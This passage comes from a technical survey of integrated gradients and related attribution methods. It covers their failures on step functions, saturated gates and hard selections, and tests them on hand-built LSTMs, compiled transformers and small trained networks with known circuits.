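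In their completeness proposition, Sundararajan and colleagues require only that $F$ be differentiable almost everywhere, which is true of the step function. Their footnote adds that $F$ must be continuous, which rules the step function out. Strictly, the output must be *absolutely* continuous along the line, meaning that it equals its starting value plus the integral of its derivative. Networks that consist of ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet this condition, but those with a threshold, an argmax or a top-$k$ step inside generally don't.

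When the line from the baseline to the input crosses jumps, the IG scores add up to the change in output minus the jumps. For example, the bank fee from the previous section is 10% of transfers below \$1,000 and 30% of transfers of \$1,000 or more. For a transfer of \$1,100 and a baseline of 0, IG gives 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 100 = \$130, but the fee is \$330. The missing \$200 is the fee's jump from \$100 to \$300 at the threshold.

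Ties between inputs cause a separate problem. The two inputs of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ are equal everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the partial derivatives don't exist at any point on it. The function is continuous and rises by 1 along the line, but a software convention determines how the two inputs share the credit for that rise. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such lines from their theorem on networks with ReLU and max layers.

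### A steep sigmoid

The function $\sigma(1000(x-0.5))$, where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, looks like the step but is smooth. Its exact IG from 0 to 1 differs from 1 by less than $10^{-200}$. But about 99% of the rise happens between 0.495 and 0.505, so a program that estimates IG from sampled gradients will miss most of the rise unless it samples in that interval.

With 20 points placed at the middle of 20 equal intervals, the points closest to 0.5 are 0.475 and 0.525. The derivative at both is about $1.4\times10^{-8}$, and the sum is about $1.4\times10^{-9}$ instead of 1. With 21 points, one falls at 0.5, where the derivative is 250, and the sum is 11.9.

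| Points | Midpoint sum | Sum with one more point |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0000000014 | 11.9 |
| 50 | 0.0018 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| 300 | 0.94 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Checking completeness catches this. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the sum of the scores with the difference in output, and to use more points if the two disagree. They usually use 20 to 300 points and aim for an error within 5%, but here the error is still slightly above 5% with 300 points. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), a paper on bank forecasting models, recommends monitoring the same discrepancy. If it shrinks as the number of points grows, the function is steep but continuous, because with an exact step it never shrinks.

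The number of points needed grows in proportion to the steepness, and a steepness of 1,000 is extreme for a single attention head. If the gap between two attention scores goes from −10 to 10 along the line, the steepness is 20, and 20 midpoints recover the full change almost exactly. IG therefore works well on many soft selections where a single gradient fails, provided the baseline and the input are on opposite sides of the switch.

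A correct total doesn't guarantee correct individual scores. Consider

$$F(x_1,x_2)=\sigma(1000(x_1-0.5))-\sigma(1000(x_2-0.7))$$

with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output is 0 at both ends, and the exact scores are 1 and −1. The 20-point sums are about $1.4\times10^{-9}$ and $-1.4\times10^{-9}$, which add up to 0, so the check passes. Repeating the calculation with a different number of points would show that the scores are unstable. So would a plot of the output along the line, which Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, recommend to all users of IG. Here the plot would show the output jumping to 1 halfway and dropping back to 0 a little later. It takes no derivatives, only the outputs at the 20 points.

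### Choosing a baseline for a selection

Even with exact integration, IG can give no credit to the scores that determine a selection. Take the earlier lookup with values (20, 50, 90) and scores (3, 7, 5), which returns 50, and use a baseline of zeros for all six numbers. Along the line from the baseline to the input, every score is multiplied by the same factor, so the second score is always the highest and the output grows steadily from 0 to 50. IG gives 50 to the second value and 0 to everything else, exactly as gradient × input did, and the attributions correctly sum to 50. The scores get no credit because the selection never changes along this line, even though they determine that the output is 50 and not 90.

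The same thing happens with the maximum of two numbers. For an input of (3, 2) and a baseline of (0, 0), the first number is larger along the whole line from baseline to input, and IG gives it the entire 3. With a baseline of (0, 1), the second number is larger for the first half of the line. The scores become 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to the change in output from 1 to 3. Because of this weakness of the straight line, *IG2* (2024) replaces both the line and the baseline. Its baseline is an input built to push the network towards a different answer.

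Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the mirror image, $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG attributes the whole change to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, also from economics, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time and averages their effects over every order. It gives each feature 1/2, because the output doesn't rise until both have switched. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one answer over the other "seems somewhat subjective".

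They generally advise picking a baseline that conveys no signal and has a near-zero output, such as a black image. A pixel that's black in both the input and the baseline then always scores zero, a known side effect that Lundstrom and colleagues illustrate with a photograph of a blackbird. One common remedy is to average over a black and a white baseline, and another is to use training images as baselines. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* gives a short proof that a baseline is necessary. If a network always outputs the same nonzero number $c$, no feature affects the output, so all the scores have to be zero, but without a baseline to subtract they would have to add up to $c$.

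For a selection, a good baseline is often an input on which the network selects something else, rather than a neutral input. Activation patching uses pairs of prompts in the same way. A zero from IG means little unless the selection is known to switch somewhere on the line between the baseline and the input. *Null importance* (2026) proves that a feature the function ignores always gets zero. However, the function may still use a feature that gets zero, as the lookup shows.

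### Flat stretches along the line

Saturation can also distort IG by adding credit that doesn't belong. Miglani and colleagues studied three image classifiers on 2,500 ImageNet pictures and split each line at the point where the output had completed 90% of its rise. For Inception-v3, that point came 28% of the way along on average. By completeness, the scores from the rest of the line sum to only a tenth of the total change, but their absolute values added up to about 2.5 times those from the first part. The ratio was 1.8 for the other two networks.

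Large scores are possible on a flat stretch because flatness along the line is only a statement about a sum. The rate at which the output changes along it is

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha}=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

and this can be near zero while thousands of pixels have sizeable positive and negative terms that cancel. Miglani and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the integral before the split. When they deleted pixels in order of score, the resulting ranking separated important from unimportant pixels better than full IG did, with an average score of 0.284 against 0.249 on Inception-v3. They had no ground truth, so deletion was the best test available, and deleted pixels can mislead a network in other ways.

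Walker and colleagues' method, Integrated Decision Gradients (IDG), weights each gradient by how fast the output is changing at that point:

$$\mathrm{IDG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{dF}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

IDG therefore gives no weight to flat stretches of the line. On ImageNet, it beat IG and three IG variants in tests that insert or delete pixels. But its scores add up to the integral of $(dF/d\alpha)^2$ rather than to the change in output. In the ReLU example, that integral is 2, while the output changes by 1. (Walker and colleagues give 2 as the score of ordinary IG, but the correct score is 1.) For the steep sigmoid, IDG gives about 167. The score grows as the sigmoid gets steeper, but it is 0 for an exact step. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) derives the general result that weighting the line unevenly usually breaks completeness.

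IDG's sampling scheme may be more useful for selections than its weighting. It computes the output at equally spaced points, then places the gradient points where the output changed most. In the IDG paper's example, 50 points placed this way matched 600 equally spaced ones. For the steep sigmoid, dividing the line into 20 intervals shows that all the change happens in the two that meet at 0.5. Placing 20 gradient points there gives an ordinary IG sum of 0.71 instead of $10^{-9}$, and another round would improve it further. Walker and colleagues found that the scheme made little difference to plain IG on image classifiers, whose outputs presumably rise less abruptly.

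Another option is to use a curved path instead of a straight one. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) uses a path on which contributions don't cancel. But its theorem assumes that the gradient is nonzero everywhere on the path except at isolated points, so it doesn't apply to paths with flat stretches.

### Giving credit for the jump itself

Lenders in the United States must explain their credit decisions, and many credit models combine neural networks with decision trees, whose outputs jump. *Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues at ZestFinance, 2019) extends IG to such models. The method finds every point where the line crosses a jump, applies ordinary IG between those points, and credits the size of each jump separately. For the bank fee, it adds the missing \$200 to IG's \$130 and gets the full \$330.

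If a function has only one feature, that feature gets all the credit for a jump. Merrill and colleagues replace the step with a series of ever steeper ramps, and IG returns the full height of the step for each ramp. This also works with several features if the jump depends on only one, as in "income above \$40,000". If the line from the baseline to the input crosses several such thresholds at the same point, their method uses a Shapley-style calculation to divide the jump among the features.

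The proof covers only boundaries perpendicular to an axis, but an argmax switches where two scores are equal, which is a diagonal line when one score is plotted against the other. A natural extension is to smooth the argmax into a softmax and lower the temperature toward zero. In the lookup with scores (3, 7, 5), suppose the second score falls from 7 to 6 while the third rises from 5 to 8. The output jumps from 50 to 90. The gap between the two scores changes by 4, with 3 coming from the third score and 1 from the second, so in the limit the third score gets 30 of the credit and the second gets 10. This division is reasonable, but Merrill and colleagues point out that different smoothings of the same jump divide the credit differently.

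*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* avoids derivatives for discrete changes. Between two runs of a bank's model, someone may have replaced a piece of code or made a policy decision, and such changes have no meaningful halfway point. The paper treats each one as a player in a Shapley calculation, which needs only the model's outputs, while IG can still handle the continuous inputs. The drawback is that the number of combinations to evaluate doubles with every added change.

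### What complete scores cannot reveal

Suppose that a network is continuous, the integration is exact and the attribution scores satisfy every axiom. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask what a user can then conclude about the model's behavior near the input. A user might want to know whether raising an applicant's credit score would raise the chance of a loan, or whether the output responds at all to a watermark on an X-ray.

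The theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then a feature's score depends only on its own function. Both IG and SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, qualify. The theorems assume that the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood in question, which is normally true of a black image or a set of training examples. They also assume that the class of possible models includes functions that behave in any specified way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it, which is true of ReLU networks of moderate size.

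Under these assumptions, any score is compatible with any local behaviour. Two functions of a single feature $x$, with baseline 0 and input 1, show why. The first is $x$ itself. The second rises at slope 2 to reach 1.5 at $x=0.75$, then falls at slope −2. Both are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for both, yet a small increase in $x$ at the input raises the first and lowers the second. Completeness ties the score to the difference between the model's outputs at the baseline and the input, whatever the model does between those points.

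The main theorem limits how well any rule can use the score to tell two local behaviours apart, such as rising and falling. Across all models in the class, the rule's guaranteed rates of correct answers for the two behaviours sum to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves. The same limit applies to detecting whether a switch lies just beyond the input. A model that is flat throughout the neighbourhood can have the same IG score as one that jumps within it.

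This is a worst-case result, and attributions could in principle be more reliable on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues give evidence that the problem is not confined to contrived models. For the family $ax^n-x$ at $x=1$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a baseline that meets a mild condition, the score and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. In almost every case, SHAP and IG were close to random guessing, both at finding the direction in which to change a feature and at finding the features that matter most locally. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular tasks. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, no method did well.

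The theorems do not rule out every use of attribution methods. All the usual methods recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. The plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes, by the definition of a derivative, although how small depends on the model. IG's scores also still correctly divide the difference in output between the input and the baseline, which is what IG is meant to do.

Running the model on changed inputs also avoids this problem. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the probability of detecting a local effect with random queries approaches 1 as the number of queries grows, provided there is a known limit on how steep the model can be. For ten features, changes of 5% and an effect of at least 1%, about 20,000 runs give a detection rate above 90%. A model with jumps has no limit on its steepness, so the guarantee doesn't apply. In practice, detection depends largely on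 the shape of the jump. If an output switches halfway through the neighbourhood and stays switched, half of all random queries will show it, but thousands of queries can miss a very narrow spike.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result, for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and shows that scoring features in groups avoids it. The redundant attention positions described earlier need a similar fix.

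### Flat paths and second derivatives

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that IG under-attributes when its path runs through a flat region. Their example is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-2)$ at the input (0, 0) with the baseline (−1, −1). The sum $x_1+x_2$ stays below 2 along the whole path, so the output and its gradient are zero and IG attributes 0 to both inputs. Moving $x_1$ to 2.1 would nevertheless raise the output to 0.1.

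No axiom fails here. The output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no difference to attribute, and 0 is correct for what IG measures. The objection is that users care about inputs beyond these two endpoints, and Bilodeau and colleagues showed that users can't in general answer questions about those inputs from IG. For the comparison between (0, 0) and (2.1, 0), IG gives $x_1$ the full 0.1.

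HETA's remedy combines three quantities for each token. The first is how much attention flows from the token to the word being predicted. The second is an estimate of the size of the prediction's second derivatives with respect to the token's embedding, which are part of the Hessian matrix. The third is how much the predicted distribution changes when the token is masked. The final score is the first quantity multiplied by a weighted sum of the other two.

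Second derivatives help where a function has zero slope but is curved, as $x^2$ is at 0, but on a plateau they vanish too. In Pramanik and colleagues' ReLU example, every second derivative at (0, 0) is zero. Second derivatives don't help in their smooth example either, $\log(1+e^z)$ for very negative $z$, because the slope and curvature shrink at the same exponential rate. The same is true of a saturated softmax. For the earlier switch of a score gap from 10 to −10, adding the second-order term moves the estimate only from −0.0009 to −0.01, while the true change is almost −1. Masking is the component that can detect a switch, because it makes a finite change and runs the model again.

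The experiments don't show clearly how much HETA improves on IG. Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages, each joining an irrelevant story to a science text that contains the answer to a question. They measured the share of attribution on the relevant words minus the share on the story. The shares add up to 1, so this difference can't exceed 1, but they report values of up to 5.10 for HETA, against about −0.3 to −0.4 for IG. A separate test on the language model GPT-J perturbs the input according to the attribution scores. HETA reached 10.3 on this test and IG 1.87, but the test favours a method that has already measured the effect of masking each token.

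## Tests on hand-built networks whose workings are known

Nobody fully knows how a trained network reaches its output, so when an attribution method assigns zero to an input, it is hard to tell whether the method missed something or the network didn't use that input. In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) removed this ambiguity by setting every weight of four small networks by hand. The study is early and none of the networks is a transformer, but anyone can check the results against the weights.

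An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a sequence one symbol at a time and keeps a memory vector $c$, which it updates at each step $t$:

$$c_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}+i_t\odot g_t,\qquad h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The new content $g$ lies between −1 and 1. The three gates lie between 0 and 1 and control how much old memory to keep ($f$), how much new content to write ($i$) and how much memory to pass on ($o$). The gates therefore do some of the routing that attention weights do in a transformer.

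Hao tested five attribution methods on four hand-built networks that solve their tasks perfectly. The methods were saliency, gradient × input, LRP, IG with an all-zero baseline, and occlusion, which replaces a symbol with zeros and records the change in output. Each symbol enters the network as a one-hot vector, and the symbol's score is the sum of the scores of the vector's entries.

### Counters

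The simplest network decides whether a string contains more a's than b's. Its memory is a single number that rises by about 0.46 for each a and falls by the same amount for each b, with all the gates fixed open. As expected, gradient × input and IG gave positive scores to a's and negative scores to b's. Saliency was zero for every symbol. The cause was cancellation rather than saturation, since the derivatives for the two entries of a symbol's vector are equal and opposite and add to zero.

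LRP gave a score of zero to every symbol in any opening stretch with equal numbers of a's and b's. In `aabbb`, the count is back at zero after four symbols, so only the last b gets a score. LRP shares relevance in proportion to each contribution, and a memory of zero contributes nothing. Hao tested this explanation by loosening the gates so that the count no longer returned exactly to zero. Each gate has the value $\sigma(m)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $m$ is normally 50. At $m=4$, where the gates are at 0.982, LRP left such stretches blank in 0.2% of 1,000 random strings, compared with 99.8% at $m=12$. Looser gates also made the network less accurate. It got 90.1% of the strings right at $m=4$ and reached 100% only at $m=7$, where 22% of the heatmaps already had these blank stretches.

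The second network looks for any of the pairs ab, bc, cd or dc in a string, with any number of other symbols in between. It has seven counters: four count the a's, b's, c's and d's, and three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair with an earlier symbol. After `aaabbc`, the first four are at 3, 2, 1 and 0 steps and the other three are at 2, 1 and 0. Only these last three affect the output. The counter for b's that complete a pair has an input gate that opens once the string has contained an a, so in `acb` the b supplies the content and the a determines whether the network writes it.

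LRP credited the b and gave the a nothing. For LSTMs, Hao used a rule that passes all the relevance at a gate to the content, just as frozen attention passes it all to the values. The other methods apart from saliency generally credited both symbols, but for `aacb`, gradient × input and occlusion gave both a's zero. Removing either a leaves the other before the b, and the gate would close only if both were removed, so occluding one has no effect. The gradient vanishes because the gate is saturated. With Hao's weights, the input to the gate's sigmoid is about 4 after one a and about 34 after two.

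Hao then varied the saturation of this network through a parameter $u$, which sets the counter's step to $\tanh(u)$, and computed heatmaps for `accb`. As $u$ rose from its usual 0.7, the score of the `a` fell and that of the `b` rose. At $u=8$ gradient × input was zero everywhere, while IG still gave nonzero scores at $u=64$. With these weights, the `a` loses its score first because the slope of its gate with respect to the a-counter's output drops from 1.7 at $u=0.7$ to 0.03 at $u=0.8$. The content written for the `b` passes through $\tanh(u)$, which flattens at larger $u$.

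IG's heatmaps also looked different at $u=8$, 16 and 64, although the three networks have almost identical step sizes and give the same classifications. Hao concluded that the idea behind implementation invariance doesn't hold in practice. The more likely culprit is the numerical integration. In this design $u$ only rescales the input, so the output has the form $G(ux)$ for a fixed function $G$, and exact IG with a zero baseline is

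$$\mathrm{IG}_i=x_i\int_0^u\frac{\partial G}{\partial x_i}(s\,x)\,ds$$

$G$ is so flat beyond $s=8$ that extending the integral to 64 changes the scores by less than a millionth. The exact heatmaps would look the same, so the differences probably come from the placement of the sample points.

### A finite-state machine

Hao's other network for the pair-finding task simulates a finite-state automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for each combination of state and symbol. Each hidden unit stands for one combination of current state and latest symbol, and only one unit is on at a time. When a symbol arrives, the new content marks every unit for that symbol. The input gate lets through only the unit that the table allows after the previous state, and the forget gate erases the old memory.

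The last symbol therefore supplies all the content, and earlier symbols matter only by opening a gate. Whenever Hao asked for an explanation of a correct answer, saliency, gradient × input and LRP marked only the last symbol. For `acb`, they marked the `b`, although removing the `a` would change the answer.

IG produced erratic scores with no obvious pattern. The weights suggest a reason. Along the line from the all-zero baseline to the input, the active unit starts near zero, which the network treats as the starting state. The gates process every symbol as if it came first until the unit's value passes one half, which happens more than halfway along the line. Most of the gradients IG averages therefore come from points where the network is not running its normal computation.

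Occlusion scores also looked odd, because replacing a symbol with zeros resets the machine to its starting state. A symbol therefore gets a nonzero score exactly when the network would classify the symbols after it differently from the whole string.

To compare the methods numerically, Hao repeatedly deleted the highest-scoring symbol of a string and recomputed the scores until none of the four pairs was left. The table gives the average share of symbols deleted across 100 random strings, so lower is better. Unlike a photograph with missing pixels, a shortened string is still a normal input for these networks.

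| Method | Counter network | Finite-state network |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 47.5% | 94.9% |
| Occlusion | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| LRP | 64.3% | 96.0% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 96.0% |
| Saliency | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| Random order | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| Best possible | 42.7% | 42.7% |

IG came close to the optimum on the counter network, but on the finite-state network it did no better than chance, within the spread of the results. The two networks classify every string identically, so a user who saw only their outputs couldn't tell which heatmaps to trust.

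### A stack

The fourth network reads the beginning of a balanced sequence of round and square brackets and predicts which closing bracket can come next. After `[([]` the answer is `)`, because the inner square pair is complete and the round bracket is the last one still open. Any number of completed pairs can follow the last open bracket, so the network has to search for it each time and can't rely on a fixed distance.

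It does so with a stack, a list in which new items go on top and only the top item can come off. An opening bracket goes onto the stack and a closing bracket removes the top item, so the last open bracket is always on top. Hao stores a round bracket as 1, a square one as −1 and an empty place as 0. For a stack of size $k$, one unit holds the top item, $k-1$ units hold the items below it, and the remaining $k+1$ record the height of the stack and whether it is empty. The network computes the top item as

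$$g=\tanh\Big(m\Big(2^k b+\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}2^{\,j-1}h_j\Big)\Big)$$

where $b$ is 1 or −1 for a new opening bracket and 0 for a closing one, and $h_j$ is the item at height $j$. Each power of two is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so the highest item determines the sign of the sum. If a round bracket lies at height 1 and a square one at height 2, the sum is proportional to 1 − 2 = −1, and the square bracket becomes the new top. The large factor $m$ then pushes the tanh almost exactly to −1 or 1.

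Saliency, gradient × input and IG gave every bracket a score of zero in every example. Saliency and gradient × input did so because, with $m=50$ as in the pair-finding networks, the derivative of the tanh is below $10^{-32}$ whenever the stack holds an open bracket.

LRP did find the matching bracket, because it doesn't use that derivative. Other brackets still open further back received progressively smaller scores, with negative signs for those of the wrong type, so the heatmap reflected the powers of two in the weights. Occlusion found the matching bracket in some examples but not others.

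The network is continuous, so exact IG satisfies completeness, meaning that its attributions sum to the difference between the outputs for the input and the baseline. The output is about 0.76 for the correct bracket and 0 for the all-zero baseline, so the attributions should sum to about 0.76. The heatmap of zeros is therefore an approximation error, which a completeness check would have caught.

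A plausible explanation, which Hao does not give, is that the sample points missed a very narrow transition, as in the earlier calculation with a steep sigmoid. For the one-symbol string `(`, with a stack of size 4 and $m=50$, the top unit has the value $\tanh(800t)$ at a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. About 99% of the rise in output therefore happens in the first 0.3% of the line. The first of 50 equally spaced midpoints falls at 1%, so the estimated score is about 0.000003 instead of 0.76. Hao's heatmaps show anything below 0.00001 as zero.

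In the counter network for pairs, where IG worked well, the gate opens gradually over roughly the last quarter of the line, so even 20 sample points would capture it. The explanation for the bracket network is still an inference, because Hao doesn't state its $m$ or the number of sample points, and longer strings add more switches along the line.

### Compiled transformers

Working out weights by hand is laborious even for an LSTM with nine units. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated this for transformers with a compiler that produces weights from short programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. RASP's "select" operation builds a table of which positions read from which, and "aggregate" averages the values at the selected positions. The compiler turns the selection into the query-key weights of an attention head and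 the averaging into its output-value weights. It turns calculations within a single position into ordinary layers that act largely as lookup tables.

One hand-built network sorts a list of distinct numbers. For (30, 10, 20), the first attention layer counts how many numbers are smaller than each entry, which gives 2, 0 and 1. These counts are the target positions, numbered from zero. In the second attention layer, each position reads the entry whose target matches it, which gives the output (10, 20, 30). The counts determine where every number goes but never appear in the output, so a method that follows only the values would connect the first output to the 10 and miss the comparisons with 30 and 20.

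According to *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026), compiled transformers use only hard attention. The softmax derivative is therefore almost zero at their attention scores. Lindner and colleagues proposed compiled models as a ground truth for testing gradient-based attribution, but didn't run the test.

Compiled transformers also differ from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each variable has its own dimensions. A method might fail on them because of these peculiarities.

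### Trained networks with planted circuits

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) kept the known program but used training to find the weights. Their benchmark has 86 small transformers, each with a planted circuit, a known set of parts and connections that computes the output. During training, they repeatedly patched activations in the transformer and made the matching replacements in the program. They penalised any difference between the two outputs, and any change in the transformer's output when they replaced a part outside the circuit. The resulting weights are distributed much like those of an ordinarily trained network.

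Gupta and colleagues compared ways of finding the planted connections in 16 of these models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is attribution patching applied to connections. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between two inputs. *Beyond Patching* (2026) says this mitigates saturation. ACDC actually patches the connections one by one. EAP did poorly, but EAP-IG with ten points was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models, which they suspect explain EAP's poor results.

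Results on another planted circuit were less clear. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with the name that occurs only once. They measured how often a method ranks a connection inside the circuit above one outside it. EAP scored between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on what replaced the removed activations. EAP-IG scored 0.81 when it averaged over internal activations but only 0.71 when it averaged over inputs. When the methods ranked whole parts of the model instead of connections, integrated gradients raised the score from 0.30 to 0.62.

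Exact patching of single connections scored 0.28, well below the 0.44 for a random ranking. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict what happens when many change together. Because the test used only one model and an exact method scored below chance, a gap of a few hundredths between EAP variants is weak evidence. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) reprinted several of these scores as competition baselines in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, but none of the new entries included a result on the planted circuit.

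Averaging again did better in the most recent comparison. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran EAP and EAP-IG 30 times each on ten InterpBench tasks, keeping as many connections as the planted circuit has. They then replaced the signals on all other connections with activations from other prompts and counted how often the reduced network gave the same answer as the full network. EAP-IG reached at least 99.7% on every task. EAP reached between 95.7% and 99.7% on eight tasks, but only 59.1% and 25.8% on the other two. Flat gradients are a plausible cause of these two failures, since averaging along a path fixed both.

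High agreement with the full network doesn't prove that a method found the planted circuit. On one task, EAP's selections agreed with the full network 99.7% of the time, while the planted circuit agreed 97.8% of the time. Geng and colleagues also show that replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the parts that remain, which can make a worse circuit score higher than a better one of the same size.

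### Whether training produces the same saturation

Hao chose the large constants that flattened the gradients, and gradients in trained networks may be less flat. This concern has some merit for the bracket network in particular, because it relies on a stack. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier experiments and reports that trained LSTMs learn to count but fail on tasks that require a stack. Training therefore seldom produces the kind of network on which every gradient method scored zero. It does produce counters, and IG did well on those.

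But the same paper gives reasons to expect considerable saturation in trained transformers. It compares a network's internal vectors with those of a copy whose weights are all 1,000 times larger, which turns soft choices into hard ones. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Small language models with 38 million parameters reached 1.00 after ordinary training. Among larger pretrained models, T5 and XLNet scored at least 0.9 in their last layer and RoBERTa scored 0.65. In the hardened small models, most heads attended either to about one position or evenly to the whole sequence, so only some of them select a position as a lookup does. These results can't show how often gradients vanish in current models, because the models tested are old and the measure compares directions, not derivatives.

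Hard selection in compiled programs isn't purely an artefact. *Counting Like Transformers* (2024) calls RASP's assumption of hard attention unrealistic, but notes that trained transformers have been observed to learn approximately that behaviour. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026), Huang, Bakalova and colleagues reversed Tracr's direction by extracting programs from small trained transformers. The method often recovered simple RASP programs from transformers that also handled inputs longer than those in training.

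Some hardness may also be necessary for a network to perform its task accurately. Hao's counter made errors on a tenth of the test strings when its gates let through 98.2% of the memory at each step, because the memory lost at each step adds up over a long string. Training a network to near-perfect accuracy on such a task therefore tends to push its gates closer to 1.

InterpBench gives the most direct answer, since nobody set its weights by hand and the gradients were still very small. Gupta and colleagues think this may be because they trained each model until it matched the program on 100% of the validation tests, a stricter standard than in ordinary training. But in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), which studies a trained two-layer transformer, attribution patching estimates were negatively correlated with the measured effects once training had converged.

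## Small trained networks that find positions or sort

Networks with as few as ten weights can learn to select by position or by rank. Their gradients come from learned weights rather than constants chosen by a designer, and in the simplest cases a reader can work out by hand what the gradients miss.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, California, released in January 2026, is a collection of such networks. The family that ARC has studied longest reads a list of numbers and outputs the position of the second-largest. For the list (5, 3, 1), the answer is the second position. Each network reads one number $x_t$ at a time and updates a vector $h$ of hidden units, which starts at zero:

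$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh}h_t+W^{hi}x_t\big)$$

After the last number, a third matrix $W^{oh}$ turns the hidden units into one logit per position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest logit. ARC describes three networks from this family and gives their accuracy on random numbers from a normal distribution:

| Numbers in the list | Hidden units | Parameters | Accuracy |
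|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.99% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% |

ARC wants to deduce each network's accuracy from its weights. It has done this for the smallest network and more or less for the middle one, but not for the largest. ARC did not test attribution methods, so the attribution scores below are derived here from the weights and features it published.

### Two numbers

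In a list of two, the second-largest number is simply the smaller one. ARC's analysis of the 10-parameter network led it to a set of hand-made weights that give the right answer every time:

$$W^{hi}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{hh}=\begin{pmatrix}-1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\quad W^{oh}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

After the first number, the hidden units hold $\max(x_0,0)$ and $\max(-x_0,0)$, and the first minus the second is $x_0$. After the second number, they hold $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_0)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_0-x_1)$. The output matrix subtracts these from each other, once in each order:

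$$\text{logit}_0=x_1-x_0,\qquad \text{logit}_1=x_0-x_1$$

For the list (3, 5), the logits are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position. The gradient of the first logit is (−1, 1), which correctly shows that raising the first number lowers this logit and raising the second number increases it. Gradient × input gives −3 and 5, which add up to the logit of 2.

For the list (5, 3), the answer is the second position, but the gradient of the first logit is still (−1, 1). Both logits are linear in the inputs, so each has the same gradient whichever position wins. An analyst who always takes the gradient of the winning logit gets 1 for the larger number and −1 for the smaller.

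The reported position, like any argmax, has a gradient of zero, but we can predict when it will change from the lead of one logit over the other. At (3, 5), the first logit leads by 4, and each unit added to the first number shrinks the lead by 2, so the reported position changes when that number reaches 5.

The trained version behaves almost as well. ARC proves that in each of six regions of the input plane, the second logit minus the first has the form $a_0x_0-a_1x_1$, with both coefficients positive. The gradient therefore always has the right signs, although its size changes from region to region. The network gets about one in 13,000 lists wrong, when the two numbers are nearly equal.

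### A third number

Longer lists require comparisons that can leave a number with no gradient. In the 432-parameter network, ARC found hidden units that approximately compute leave-one-out maxima, meaning the largest number in the list when one number is left out. ARC then built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima with 22 hidden units and reaches 99% accuracy.

For the list (5, 3, 1), the three leave-one-out maxima are:

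| Number left out | Largest of the others | Derivative with respect to the third number | Largest of the others if the third number is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (5) | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Second (3) | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Third | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The derivative with respect to the third number is zero in every row, so by the chain rule it is also zero for any logit computed from these maxima alone. Yet raising the third number from 1 to 4 changes the answer from the second position to the third. As with the lookup, raising the number has no effect until it passes a competing value, in this case at 3.

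As in the lookup, IG with a baseline of zeros can't help, because scaling all the numbers together never changes their order. The networks in this family have no biases, so the same hidden units stay active along the whole line from the baseline to the input, and both IG and basic LRP equal gradient × input.

A baseline with a different ranking does reveal the comparison. From the baseline (5, 3, 4) to the input (5, 3, 1), the first of the maxima falls from 4 to 3. Its derivative with respect to the third number is 1 for the first third of the line and 0 for the rest, so IG attributes −3 × 1/3 = −1, the whole change, to the third number.

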